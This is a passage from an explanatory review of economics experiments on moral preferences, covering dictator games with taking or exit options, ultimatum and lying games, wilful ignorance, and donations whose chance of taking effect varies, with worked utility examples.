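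Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, studied 288 students in Brno, Czechia, and measured what dictators thought recipients expected of them. In some treatments recipients entered the game at random, and in others they chose whether to enter. With random entry, the option to take money lowered the share of givers from 64 to 42 per cent, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. When recipients chose to enter, the share fell only from 50 to 43 per cent. The difference between these two falls was not significant either, so it is unclear whether voluntary entry weakens the effect.

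| Experiment | Givers when dictators could only give | Givers when they could also take |
|---|---|---|
| List, taking $1 | 71% of 24 | 35% of 46 |
| List, taking up to $5 | 71% of 24 (same baseline) | 10% of 50 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, unearned money | 74% of 111 | 34% of 109 |
| Cappelen and colleagues, earned money | 71% of 106 | 36% of 104 |
| Abraham and Krčál, random entry | 64% of 33 | 42% of 38 |
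| Abraham and Krčál, voluntary entry | 50% of 36 | 43% of 37 |

The change in expectations was clearer. Dictators began with 375 units of money. With random entry, those who could only give believed on average that recipients expected to receive 25 units, while those who could also take believed that recipients expected to lose 17. Dictators may therefore give less when they can also take because they believe that others expect less of them. This also fits Krupka and Weber's finding that people rate keeping everything as less inappropriate when taking is possible. But Abraham and Krčál asked about expectations after the dictators had chosen, and some dictators may have adjusted their answers to excuse their choices.

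A norm that depends on the options can be calculated from the payoffs alone, without using anyone's opinion. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov calculate the dissatisfaction of each option this way, with lower dissatisfaction making an option more appropriate, and their measure also changes when taking is possible. In List's game the two players share a fixed total, so the dissatisfaction of an option is the sum of its distances from all the other options. In the baseline, this is 15 for giving $2.50, the equal split, and 27.5 for giving nothing, which makes the equal split much more appropriate. The option to take $1 is 3.5 away from the equal split and 1 away from giving nothing, so adding it raises the totals to 18.5 and 28.5 and shrinks the equal split's advantage from 12.5 to 10. If dictators can take up to $5 in steps of 50 cents, the totals are 67.5 for the equal split and 55 for giving nothing,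 and giving nothing becomes the most appropriate choice.

This matches the direction of List's results, although the model can't predict the size of the fall without an estimate of how much people care about the norm. So the experiments with a taking option count against a utility that depends only on the payoffs people end up with, but not against a rule that also depends on the payoffs they could have had. The measure can't explain why dictators took less when the players had earned their money, because the available payoffs were the same as when they hadn't.

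### The same offer with a different alternative

In the Ultimatum Game, experimenters can change the proposer's options without changing the responder's. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between only two offers. One was always 8/2 (8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder). The other was 5/5 in one version and 10/0 in another. In both versions, a responder offered 8/2 chooses between that split and nothing for either player, so under Fehr and Schmidt's formula the other offer should not affect the choice.

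Responders rejected 8/2 more often when the alternative was 5/5 than when it was 10/0. The direction of this effect is better established than its size. According to *Fairness overrides reputation*, 9 per cent of responders in the original experiment rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 10/0, but almost 28 per cent did in a later study by Sutter. In *The other side of the coin*, a study of the hormone oxytocin, participants rejected 55 per cent of 8/2 offers when the proposer could have made a fair offer and 22 per cent when the proposer had no alternative.

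An obvious explanation is that responders care about what the proposer meant. An offer of 2 is stingy if the proposer could have offered 5, but fairly kind if she could have offered nothing. Economists have built models of reciprocity on this idea, and *Reciprocity models revisited* describes twelve small ultimatum games designed to test two of them. In one of the models, the kindness of an offer is the amount offered minus the midpoint between the most and the least that the proposer could have given. If the alternative is 5/5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the kindness of 8/2 is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. If the alternative is 10/0, the midpoint is 1 and the kindness is +1. A responder who wants to repay unkindness will therefore reject 8/2 more readily when the alternative is 5/5 than when it is 10/0.

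Such a responder may think that stingy people deserve punishment, or may simply be angry. We can't tell which from rejection rates alone, so Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as Expected*, also asked responders what they considered fair. Proposers could offer 5/5 or 8/2, or let a coin flip decide between the two, and the researchers varied what responders knew about the coin. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* (Castelli, Massaro and colleagues, 2014) reports that almost all of these adult responders considered 5/5 fair, while 14 to 17 per cent said the same of 8/2 and 57 to 64 per cent of the coin flip. When an 8/2 offer might have come from either the coin or the proposer, only 18 per cent of responders rejected it. By comparison, adults reject almost half of offers of 20 per cent or less when another person makes them.

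Adult responders in this experiment mostly acted in line with their own judgements of fairness, and Capraro and Perc take this as evidence that personal norms drive rejections. Bicchieri and Chavez emphasise normative expectations, which are roughly the same as injunctive norms. Their proposers' behaviour fits that emphasis better. Proposers chose the coin more often than the equal split when responders could see whether they had used it, but chose 8/2 more often than the equal split when responders couldn't tell. A proposer who cared mainly about her own standard of fairness would have had no reason to be less fair when she could blame the coin. But responders who blamed the coin were less likely to reject, so proposers also had money at stake, and their choices are weak evidence about moral motives of any kind.

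Castelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 102 Italian primary-school children, who played for tokens that they could exchange for sweets or stickers. About 95 per cent of the responders said that the coin was fair. Yet 13 of 17 rejected an 8/2 offer that they knew the coin had produced, about the same proportion as when the proposer had chosen 8/2 directly (four of five, a very small group). Those 13 explained that they wanted as many tokens as the other child, and they behaved much as inequality aversion predicts, despite approving of the procedure. A child could think the coin flip fair but its result unfair, and very few of the children called 8/2 itself fair. Even so, the children's stated judgement of the coin did not predict their choices, so researchers can't assume that people act on every moral judgement they express.

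### When the money requires a lie

Gneezy introduced the sender-receiver game in 2005. A sender and a receiver divide some money according to either option A or option B, and only the sender knows what each option pays. The sender tells the receiver that one of the options will earn the receiver more, and the receiver then picks an option. Suppose A pays the sender $5 and the receiver $6, while B pays the sender $6 and the receiver $5. A sender who wants the extra dollar has to falsely claim that B will earn the receiver more.

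Many senders told the truth even though they earned less by doing so. This could be generosity, because the truth also earned the receiver an extra dollar. Gneezy therefore had people choose between the same allocations in a Dictator Game, where nobody had to say anything. Capraro and Perc report that people were less likely to choose an allocation when it required a lie.

The comparison is harder to interpret because a sender who expects the receiver to distrust her might tell the truth to trick the receiver into picking the other option. Later versions of the game remove this problem by giving the receiver no active choice, and Capraro and colleagues note that the results are similar.

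Other experiments removed generosity as a reason for honesty. Suppose the truth earns each player $5 and a lie earns each of them $6. The lie makes both players richer without changing the gap between them, so a sender motivated by self-interest, inequality aversion or social welfare should lie. Capraro and Perc cite three studies in which a significant proportion of senders told the truth, even though this earned both players less.

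People are also often honest when no other participant is involved. In the die-under-cup task, they roll a die where nobody else can see it and receive a payment that depends on the number they report. Experimenters can't tell who lied, but they can estimate how many did by comparing the reports with the even spread expected if everyone were honest. Capraro and colleagues describe several studies that found people tend to report honestly even when it costs them money.

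This is strong evidence that many people dislike lying, whatever the payoffs. It is weaker evidence for the moral preference hypothesis, which is also meant to explain giving and cooperation. Nobody has to lie to keep $10 in a Dictator Game, so a specific dislike of lying would not explain why dictators give.

In 2015, Biziou-van-Pol and colleagues had the same people play several games to see whether honesty was related to generosity and cooperation. Participants who refused to tell a lie that would benefit both players also tended to give more in the Dictator Game and cooperate more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A general wish to do right could produce this correlation, but so could a wish to look good to the experimenter. When the lie would help the other player at the liar's expense, more generous and cooperative people tended to be more willing to lie. Outcome-based preferences easily explain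 this second result, because such a lie is another way of giving money away. They can't explain the first, because people who care more about others' payoffs have more reason to tell a lie that benefits both players.

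## Experiments on avoiding the choice or the facts

Suppose Carla gives away half of her $10 because she would feel guilty about keeping it, or because she doesn't want the recipient to think badly of her. In an ordinary Dictator Game, she behaves like someone who wants to do what is right. But she may behave differently if she can avoid the decision, or avoid finding out how her choice affects the other person. She might even pay for either opportunity to escape guilt or shame, whereas someone who wants to do what is right would have no obvious reason to use it.

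### Paying to leave the game

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students at Carnegie Mellon University to act as dictators, each dividing $10 with another student in the room. The recipients had come for an unrelated task and didn't yet know about the game. After the dictators had written down their gifts, the experimenters unexpectedly offered them the option to take $9 and leave instead. If a dictator left, the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game. Otherwise, the recipient would get the gift and read the instructions.

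Eleven of the 40 dictators (28 per cent) took the $9 and left. Two of them had planned to keep the whole $10, so they gave up a dollar just to keep the recipient from knowing. In a second experiment, nine of 21 dictators left. Across the two experiments, 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something withdrew their gift by leaving.

A dictator who cares only about her own money should stay and keep $10. One who also cares about the recipient's money should stay too, because by giving $1 she would have the same $9 as if she left, and the recipient would have $1 more. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a β of 0.6, the utility of leaving is 9 − 0.6 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2 for giving $1 and 5 for an equal split. A simple wish to do good can't explain leaving either, because a dictator who planned to give $5 could still give it after hearing the offer. By leaving, she gains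 $4 and the recipient loses $5.

The second experiment used a "private" version of the game, in which 24 other dictators knew that the recipient would never learn about the game. Any gift would arrive with a note thanking the recipient for their time and describing the money as an additional payment. The divisions and the $9 offer were the same as before, yet only one of the 24 left, compared with nine of 21 in the ordinary version. This rules out explaining the exits with a utility function that ranks $9 for the dictator and nothing for the recipient above every division of the $10.

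The private game also helps test other explanations. Dictators might have left because the offer seemed to hint that they should, because they wanted to escape responsibility for the recipient, or because they disliked having to choose. These reasons apply equally when the recipient knows nothing, so they don't explain the difference between the two games. The groups were small, but the difference was large and statistically significant.

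Dana and colleagues conclude that many dictators give what they think the recipient expects. They adapt a formula from a model of tipping:

U = 10 − g − a · |e − g|

Here g is the gift, e is the gift that the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a is how much she minds missing that expectation. If e is $5, a dictator whose a is above 1 gives $5 and gets a utility of 5, while one whose a is below 1 gives nothing and gets 10 − 5a. Leaving reduces e to zero and gives a utility of 9. Everyone whose a is above 0.2 should therefore leave, including all who would have given $5.

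But 26 of the 43 who planned to give something stayed. In the private game, 13 of 24 dictators planned to give, though the recipient expected nothing. The average gift in that game was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary version, but the difference could be due to chance. So a wish to meet expectations explains why many people leave, but some dictators also seem to care about the recipient or about doing right.

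### Leaving at no cost

In *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (working paper 2006, journal article 2012), Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let dictators leave without losing any money. Participants first played an ordinary Dictator Game. They then chose between playing it again and leaving with the whole sum. If they left, the recipient never learned that there could have been a game.

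In the first stage, 74 per cent shared something. When they could leave, only 30 per cent shared, and the average gift fell from 27 to 12 per cent of the sum. This contradicts a stable concern for payoffs even more directly than the $9 offer does. If Carla gives $3 when she has to play, she prefers $7 for herself and $3 for the recipient to $10 for herself and nothing for the recipient. Leaving gives her $10 and the recipient nothing, so a stable concern for payoffs would lead her to stay and give $3 again.

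Lazear and colleagues sorted participants by their behaviour. About 29 per cent shared in both stages and seemed to like sharing. Another 41 per cent shared when they had to play but left when they could, which suggests that they only disliked not sharing. A further 24 per cent shared in neither stage. The rest fitted none of these patterns.

In a third stage, the researchers raised the sum in the game but not the payment for leaving. Of the people who had left, those who had given least came back first, while those who had given most returned only for a large increase. So some of the people who looked most generous in the ordinary game were especially keen to avoid it. Lazear and colleagues compare them to pedestrians who give to a beggar when asked but would rather cross the street.

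### Choosing not to know

Leaving removes the whole decision. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), instead let dictators avoid one fact, which was how their choice affected the recipient. The dictator chose between A, which paid her $6, and B, which paid her $5. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to follow either of two patterns:

| Dictator's choice | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
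|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, recipient $1 | Dictator $6, recipient $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, recipient $5 | Dictator $5, recipient $1 |

In the baseline, dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, and 74 per cent chose the fair option. In the other treatment, dictators saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to reveal the recipient's at no cost. Only 56 per cent clicked. The share choosing the fair option fell to 37 per cent among all dictators whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, whether or not they clicked.

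A dictator who would choose B in a known conflict should always click. If she chooses A without clicking, the recipient is equally likely to get $1 or $5. If she clicks, she can choose A when their interests agree and B when they conflict, as she prefers. With a β of 0.6, choosing A without clicking gives her an average utility of (3 + 5.4)/2 = 4.2, and clicking first gives her (5 + 5.4)/2 = 5.2. Someone who wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should find the information just as attractive, because she can't tell which option is right without it.

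Selfish dictators have no reason to click, since they choose A either way. But only 26 per cent of dictators chose A in the baseline, while 44 per cent stayed ignorant in the other treatment. Unless this difference is due to chance, some of those who stayed ignorant would have chosen B if they had known.

Kuang and colleagues found that dictators also chose selfishly more often when they had other excuses. In one version of the game, two dictators decided together, and either could secure the fair result alone. In another, a computer could cut in and decide for a slow dictator, so the recipient could not be sure who was to blame.

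People may fail to click the button out of laziness, impatience or a habit of leaving things as they are. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced it with two folders, one with the recipient's payoffs and one without. Dictators had to open one of them, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters also arranged the payments so that they couldn't tell who had chosen what. The results were similar to those with the button, although there were only 27 dictators.

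| Experiment | Chose B when they knew of the conflict | Chose B in a conflict when they could stay ignorant | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |

Larger collections of data confirm the pattern but suggest a smaller effect on generosity. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. A later review, *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), reports that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent) chose to stay ignorant in 14 studies that used this game. The share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the studies.

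Some of this variation comes from screen design. One experiment found that ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Inattention may therefore explain much of the ignorance, but probably not all of it, because Grossman and Hua also report that people readily click when ignorance would not excuse a selfish choice, and some studies found people who stayed ignorant even when it cost them money. Studies with Norwegian participants and with donations to charity, however, have found no effect.

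### Instructions and other people's ignorance

People can also ignore the facts because they think somebody has already decided what they should do. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, tested this online with 784 Americans, who played the dictator in the same game for tokens worth ten cents each. One group saw no request, one a request to choose A, and one a request to choose B. The instructions reminded participants that they were free not to comply, and the requests did not mention whether to look at the recipient's payoffs.

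Without a request, 32 per cent of participants looked, compared with 25 per cent with a request for either option. If people mainly wanted an excuse for selfishness, the request for A should have discouraged looking more than the request for B, which asked them to give up money. Hoeft and colleagues instead draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that an authoritative rule gives people a reason to stop weighing other considerations. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop was only just significant and the experiment had little power to detect a difference between the two requests.

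The requests affected what dictators chose much more than whether they looked. Among dictators who did not look, about 86 per cent chose A without a request, 97 per cent when asked to choose A and 35 per cent when asked to choose B. Even among those who looked and found that B would leave both players poorer, about 21 per cent chose it when asked to, against 3 per cent without a request. Those who obeyed may have thought they ought to, or they may have been trying to please the experimenter. Hoeft and colleagues deliberately used a demand effect to imitate legal authority, so their results can't separate these motives.

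Other people's behaviour can provide an excuse too. In *I didn't know either*, Hua (2025) asked 1,020 Americans to predict how many earlier dictators had revealed the recipient's payoffs. Then, before playing the game themselves, some learned that 10, 30 or 70 per cent of dictators in a previous study had stayed ignorant, while others received no figure. Those who read that 70 per cent had stayed ignorant were 12 percentage points more likely to do so than those who read 10 per cent. The 206 participants who had expected most people to stay ignorant reacted most, and the 10 per cent message reduced ignorance among them by about 20 points compared with the other conditions.

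The descriptive norm affected whether people looked, but Hua found no sign that they made up a norm that suited them. Participants who knew from the start that they would be dictators predicted as much ignorance as those who learned it only later. Asking for a prediction may also have made people more likely to look. Among participants given no figure, 32 per cent stayed ignorant, compared with 62 per cent in an earlier study that did not ask for predictions, though other differences between the two studies may explain the gap.

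### Protecting a moral self-image

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have modelled people as unsure how moral they are and as judging themselves by their own actions, much as they would judge a stranger. People enjoy thinking well of themselves, so they will give something up to keep that opinion, but they may also avoid situations that would test it. In 2017, Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele applied this idea to wilful ignorance. When people know that the players' interests conflict, choosing A is clear evidence of selfishness, and it is weaker evidence if they choose without looking.

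For example, suppose half of all people are caring and half are selfish. In a known conflict, caring people choose B and selfish people choose A. Also suppose 40 per cent of caring people and 60 per cent of selfish people choose A without looking. Carla judges herself by these figures, and being certain that she is caring, rather than certain that she is selfish, is worth $1.10 to her.

| What Carla does | Money | Probability that she is caring | Utility |
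|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, finds a conflict, chooses A | $6 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Looks, finds a conflict, chooses B | $5 | 1 | 6.10 |
| Looks, finds no conflict, chooses A | $6 | 0.6 | 6.66 |
| Doesn't look, chooses A | $6 | 0.4 | 6.44 |

In a known conflict, Carla chooses B. Looking therefore gives her an average of (6.10 + 6.66)/2 = 6.38, which is less than the 6.44 she gets by not looking. So she doesn't look, although she would have been fair if she had known. She would choose A even in a known conflict if a good self-image were worth less than $1 to her, and she would look if it were worth more than $1.25.

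Concern for self-image explains why dictators avoid information better than it explains why they leave the game. A dictator who keeps the money in the private game knows what she has done, so if she cared only about her opinion of herself, she would have as much reason to leave as in the ordinary game. Almost nobody left the private game, which suggests that the dictators who left the ordinary game cared about the recipient's opinion or disappointment. In Hua's experiment, recipients never learned whether the dictator had looked. A dictator who cared only about their opinion could safely look and then choose A, so a wish to avoid looking more likely comes from concern for her self-image.

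### The reply from moral preferences

A defender of the moral preference hypothesis can reply that self-image depends on a personal norm. Choosing A in a known conflict damages Carla's opinion of herself only if she thinks it is wrong. If she thought everyone was entitled to the larger payoff, she would have no reason to hide the conflict from herself. Some dictators who kept everything seem to have thought this way. In interviews, participants told Dana and colleagues that one ought to keep all $10.

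The norm might also concern what a person knowingly does. Spiekermann and Weiss (2013), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, distinguish people who think the right action depends on the facts from people who think it depends on what they believe. In their model, the first group seeks as much information as possible, while the second seeks only information that is likely to reduce what the norm demands of them. Someone who thinks it is wrong to knowingly leave another person with $1 can obey that norm by not finding out whether their choice would do so.

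Capraro and Perc's formula allows this only if Carla gives a high rating to choosing A without looking. Suppose her μ is still 8, and she rates both choosing B in a known conflict and choosing A when their interests agree at 0.9. Looking then has an average utility of 5.5 + 8 × 0.9 = 12.7. Choosing A without looking pays $6, so she stays ignorant only if she rates it above (12.7 − 6)/8, or about 0.84. If she rates it at 0.5 and still doesn't look, either the model is wrong about her or her μ is much lower than 8.

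The reply shows that the self-image account depends on a standard of right and wrong, though it could be society's standard rather than Carla's own. It doesn't show that people want to meet that standard. A person who wants to do right as such would want to know the facts, but one who wants to believe she did right may be better off not knowing them.

Experimenters could therefore ask people how wrong it is not to look, and then see whether they look. Hua collected such ratings after people had chosen. The message about other dictators changed how socially appropriate people rated ignorance, but not how appropriate they personally thought it was. The message also changed behaviour, so something other than the personal norm seems to have mattered, unless the message changed how much people cared about that norm.

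Grossman and Hua report that people often look for information when it doesn't increase their sense of obligation. This fits both the self-image account and a norm about what one knowingly does, but not a wish to do whatever is actually right. However, a few people avoid information about their own payoffs so that temptation won't stop them from helping. They seem to be protecting their conduct as well as their opinion of it.

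Another test would be to emphasise morality before people decide whether to look. Those who want to do right should then look more often, while those protecting their self-image might look less. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, suggests that moralistic language threatens people's self-image and encourages ignorance, but says this needs more systematic testing. In the studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed, labelling a choice as corrupt or appealing to empathy did not affect whether people looked. The self-image account also predicts that people will be more generous when their choice is unlikely to take effect, because they can then feel generous at little expected cost.

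## Experiments that vary the chance that a choice takes effect

A sense of duty, like concern for self-image, can make people more generous when their choice is unlikely to take effect. Chen and Schonger (2022) used this prediction in *Social preferences or sacred values* to look for motives that don't depend on consequences.

In one version of the Dictator Game, the experimenters carry out a person's decision with probability p. Otherwise, they impose a fixed division that doesn't depend on her choice. She knows p and the fixed division before she decides.

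### Why the odds may not matter

Suppose Carla has $10, cares only about consequences, and will keep all the money if her decision doesn't take effect. Her expected utility from giving g is

p · u(10 − g, g) + (1 − p) · u(10, 0)

The second part is the same for every gift, and p scales the first part equally for all of them. So the gift that is best when p is 1 is also best when p is 0.1. A low p reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit of generosity in the same proportion.

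People often violate expected utility theory, so Chen and Schonger prove the result from a weaker assumption called first-order stochastic dominance. Here it means that if Carla prefers outcome X to outcome Y, she also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Suppose she gives $3 rather than $1 when p is 0.5. If she preferred the outcome of giving $1, she would have given $1. So she likes the outcome of giving $3 at least as much, and by the same assumption she likes giving $3 at least as much at every other p. Several theories that can explain violations of expected utility, such as cumulative prospect theory, satisfy this assumption.

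Someone who puts duty before everything else also won't respond to changes in p, the chance that her choice takes effect. In Chen and Schonger's model, she first rules out every choice that falls short of her duty and then considers consequences only to choose among the rest, and p affects neither step.

The odds matter to someone who weighs duty against consequences. Suppose Carla thinks she ought to give $5, and chooses g to maximise

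−p · g − (k/2) · (5 − g)²

The first term is the expected cost of the gift, which she pays only if her decision takes effect. The second is her discomfort at choosing less than she ought to, and k is how strongly she feels it. The second term doesn't contain p, because she will have made the choice even if it doesn't take effect. Giving slightly more costs her an expected p per dollar and reduces the discomfort by k(5 − g) per dollar. She does best when these are equal, so g = 5 − p/k. The table shows her gifts if k is 0.25, next to those of people with simpler motives.

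| What the person cares about | Gift if p = 1 | Gift if p = 0.5 | Gift if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own money | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Payoffs, with Fehr and Schmidt's β at 0.6 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Only a duty to give half | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Her own money and a duty to give half | $1 | $3 | $4.60 |

As p falls, the gift moves towards the amount the person thinks she ought to give, so it would shrink if that amount were less than she would like to give. Chen and Schonger also show that the gift can move away from that amount if her utility isn't simply the sum of a part for duty and a part for money.

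If gifts change with p, at least some people are not pure consequentialists, unless they violate dominance. If gifts don't change, people might care only about consequences, only about duty, or have moral preferences that this test can't detect. For example, Carla may think sharing is right because of the good it does. A gift that will probably never arrive then has less moral value to her, so her moral motive shrinks along with the cost. In Capraro and Perc's formula, p matters only if her rating of each option stays the same when p changes. If it does, then in the earlier example, where sharing was rated 0.9 and keeping everything 0.1, a person would share if her μ was above 6.25p, which is 6.25 when the choice is certain to count and 0.625 when p is 0.1.

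### Envelopes and a shredder

Chen and Schonger ran their first experiment in Zurich with 264 people aged 18 to 30. Participants wrote down how much of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one session) to give to Doctors Without Borders, and sealed the paper in an envelope. The experimenters then spun a wheel in public, opened some envelopes and shredded the rest unread. The chance that an envelope would count was 3 in 16 for some participants and 15 in 16 for others. If an envelope didn't count, the charity got either nothing or the whole sum, depending on the group.

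Decisions that had no effect were shredded, so nobody, including the experimenters, could learn about them, and only 71 decisions were left to analyse. The average donation was 38 per cent of the sum when the decision would probably not count and 25 per cent when it probably would. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level in a regression, though a comparison of medians gave a p-value of 0.04.

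| Chance that the decision counted | Donation if the charity otherwise got nothing | Donation if the charity otherwise got everything |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 16 | 40% | 34% |
| 15 in 16 | 28% | 20% |

The second experiment was online, with 902 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who divided 50 cents with the Red Cross. The chance that their decision would count was 1, 5, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. The average donation rose steadily from 18 per cent of the money when the decision was certain to count to 27 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent. The overall trend was significant, but the chance explained less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. Chen and Schonger used four rules for what the charity would get if the decision did not count. Donations rose as the chance fell under all four, but the trend was not significant under any one alone. There was no shredder, so the experimenters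 saw every decision.

When a choice had a 1 in 100 chance of taking effect, giving away all 50 cents cost half a cent on average, yet people offered only about a quarter of the money. If most of them had weighed their own money against a duty to give half, the average should have been much closer to half. Chen and Schonger assume that everyone has the same ideal gift and estimate it at about 25 per cent. Alternatively, a minority may have felt a stronger duty and the rest none.

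Their attempt to combine duty with inequality aversion was less successful. With plausible values of α and β, the estimates were inconsistent with any positive weight on consequences. But people who put no weight on consequences wouldn't respond to the chance that their choice takes effect, so the combined model can't explain the main result.

Chen and Schonger compare their findings with a puzzle about bone marrow donation. Bergstrom and colleagues found that people were less likely to join the donor register if they belonged to an ethnic group whose members were more likely to be called on to donate. This fits the idea that duty has more influence when acting on it is unlikely to require a sacrifice. But people who join can still withdraw, and the groups may differ in other ways.

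### Fairness on average and lack of attention

A person might care about how much the charity gets on average, which would violate dominance without involving duty. Suppose Carla wants the charity to get an average of $4 out of $10, and p is 0.8. If the charity otherwise gets nothing, she has to offer $5, because 0.8 × 5 = 4. If it otherwise gets everything, she only has to offer $2.50, because 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. So a lower p should make her more generous in the first case and less generous in the second. In Zurich, donations rose in both cases as p fell, which rules out this motive as the main explanation.

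The fixed division may still have had some influence. Donations in Zurich were six to eight percentage points lower when the charity would otherwise get everything, and the medians differed significantly. Neither a simple concern for consequences nor the formula with duty explains this, because the fixed division is irrelevant to the choice in both. Perhaps some participants were trying to offset the division that chance might impose. The online workers didn't follow this pattern. They gave 20 per cent when the charity would otherwise get nothing and 22 per cent when it would get everything.

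People may also think less about a decision that will probably not count, and fall back on a habit of sharing. If so, they should decide faster when p is low. Participants in Zurich took about as long to decide at either probability, and those who took longer didn't give less. Online, Chen and Schonger could measure only the length of the whole session. Sessions were shorter when the decision was certain to count, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Time is a crude measure of attention, though, since someone can spend a minute on a decision while thinking about something else.

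### Paying one person in ten

Experimenters often save money by paying only some participants, or by paying for one decision chosen at random. If Chen and Schonger are right, this makes people look more generous than they would be if every decision counted. The practice provides further tests of their prediction.

The results are mixed. *Shall We Pay All?* (Clot et al., 2018) found that people behaved very similarly in a Dictator Game whether all participants were paid or only a fraction, such as one in ten. When the money was hypothetical, far fewer people kept it all and far more split it equally.

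Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, ran a larger comparison online. They paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in another and nobody in a third. Each participant was equally likely to be the dictator or the recipient, so even in the first group a decision took effect only half the time. When the sum to divide was £1, the 1,195 participants gave about 42 per cent on average, and the groups did not differ significantly. When it was £5, with 308 participants, the average was 31.4 per cent when everyone was paid, 42.4 per cent when one in ten was paid and 41.1 per cent when the money was hypothetical.

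We would expect the £5 result if people weigh money against duty. The lack of an effect at £1 could also fit, if duty concerns the share of the money and people barely mind losing a few pence. But then the odds shouldn't have mattered in Chen and Schonger's online experiment either, where people had only 50 cents to divide.

Another explanation, from Brañas-Garza and colleagues, is that people respond to the expected value of the money. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth 50p on average, and people tend to share small sums more generously. This would be a mistake for someone who cares only about consequences, because whenever her decision takes effect, she is dividing £5, not 50p. But it is an easy mistake, and people could make it without any sense of duty.

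Participants may also misjudge the odds. In another study, Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Fewer than 30 per cent of those who had read that payments were hypothetical thought there was no chance of it. This rose to about 70 per cent when the instructions said that the money was not real, and participants given those instructions also gave more (£2.03 out of £5 on average, compared with £1.64).

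### A cheap way to look good

Shredding an envelope hides a decision from other people, but the person who made it still remembers it. If Carla enjoys thinking of herself as generous, she can offer $5 at an average cost of about 94 cents when her choice has a 3-in-16 chance of taking effect. The term (k/2) · (5 − g)² could therefore represent damage to her self-image just as well as discomfort at neglecting a duty. Chen and Schonger argue that the two motives are conceptually different, since economists often model self-image as an investment with long-term consequences, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

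A concern for self-image can also reduce generosity, if people use the odds as an excuse. Regner and Matthey (2021), in *Actions and the Self*, compared the two possibilities in a trust game with 128 students in Jena, Germany. One student could send money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the second student decided how much to return. Students made this decision for a return that was certain to go through and for returns that had a 90 or 80 per cent chance. Half of them also considered a 50 per cent chance. If the return failed, the second student kept all the money.

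As the chance fell, 41 students returned less, 21 returned more and 55 didn't change their returns. The other 11 never returned anything. The students who returned less may have told themselves that their decision might not matter. They may also have cared what the sender thought, and the sender, who learned only the outcome, could mistake a selfish choice for bad luck. In Chen and Schonger's experiment, by contrast, everyone could see whether an envelope counted, and the charity didn't know who the donors were. Another difference is that Regner and Matthey's students answered for each probability in turn and could see their earlier answers, which may have influenced their later ones.

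Andreoni and Bernheim ran a Dictator Game in which recipients knew how likely chance was to determine the division, but not whether it had. According to Chen and Schonger, dictators became more generous as their decisions became more likely to count. A dictator whose choice rarely counts can keep everything and let the recipient blame chance. So whether people become more or less generous when their choices are less likely to count depends partly on what others can find out.

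In *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving*, Grossman tested directly whether dictators give in order to look good to themselves. According to Regner and Matthey's summary, dictators chose between two divisions that took effect either for certain or with a chance of one in three. Grossman found little evidence that dictators gave to look good to themselves, and stronger evidence that they wanted to look good to others. People should give more at low odds whether they give for self-image or from duty, so the lack of clear evidence for that increase counts against both explanations.

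The effect of image concerns also depends on how experimenters ask the question. *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (Bénabou, Falk and colleagues, 2024) compares a single direct choice with a price list, in which people say yes or no at a series of prices and one randomly chosen answer counts. Image concerns inflate generosity under both methods.

The online appendix to *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* gives a formula for the direct choice. Suppose the value people place on doing a good deed is spread evenly between $0 and $100. Those who do it then value it $50 more on average than those who don't, wherever the dividing line between the two groups falls. If Carla would pay 20 cents for each dollar that others add to their estimate of how much she values the deed, she will pay up to $10 more for it than it is worth to her.

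With a price list, a person can also say yes at a very high price knowing that this answer will probably not count. In the model, direct choices inflate generosity more than price lists do when image concerns are weak, and less when they are strong. Bénabou and colleagues found this reversal in an experiment with life-saving donations (*Eliciting Moral Preferences*, 2022). So a person who says yes at every price on a list may consider a life sacred, or she may say yes because she will probably never have to pay.

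## Experiments that change only the wording

Experimenters can also change only the words that describe the options, the odds and the money. This is the simplest test of outcome-based preferences, but in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma it works only if the wording doesn't change how players expect each other to act. Much of the dispute about these experiments is over whether it does.

### Names for the Prisoner's Dilemma

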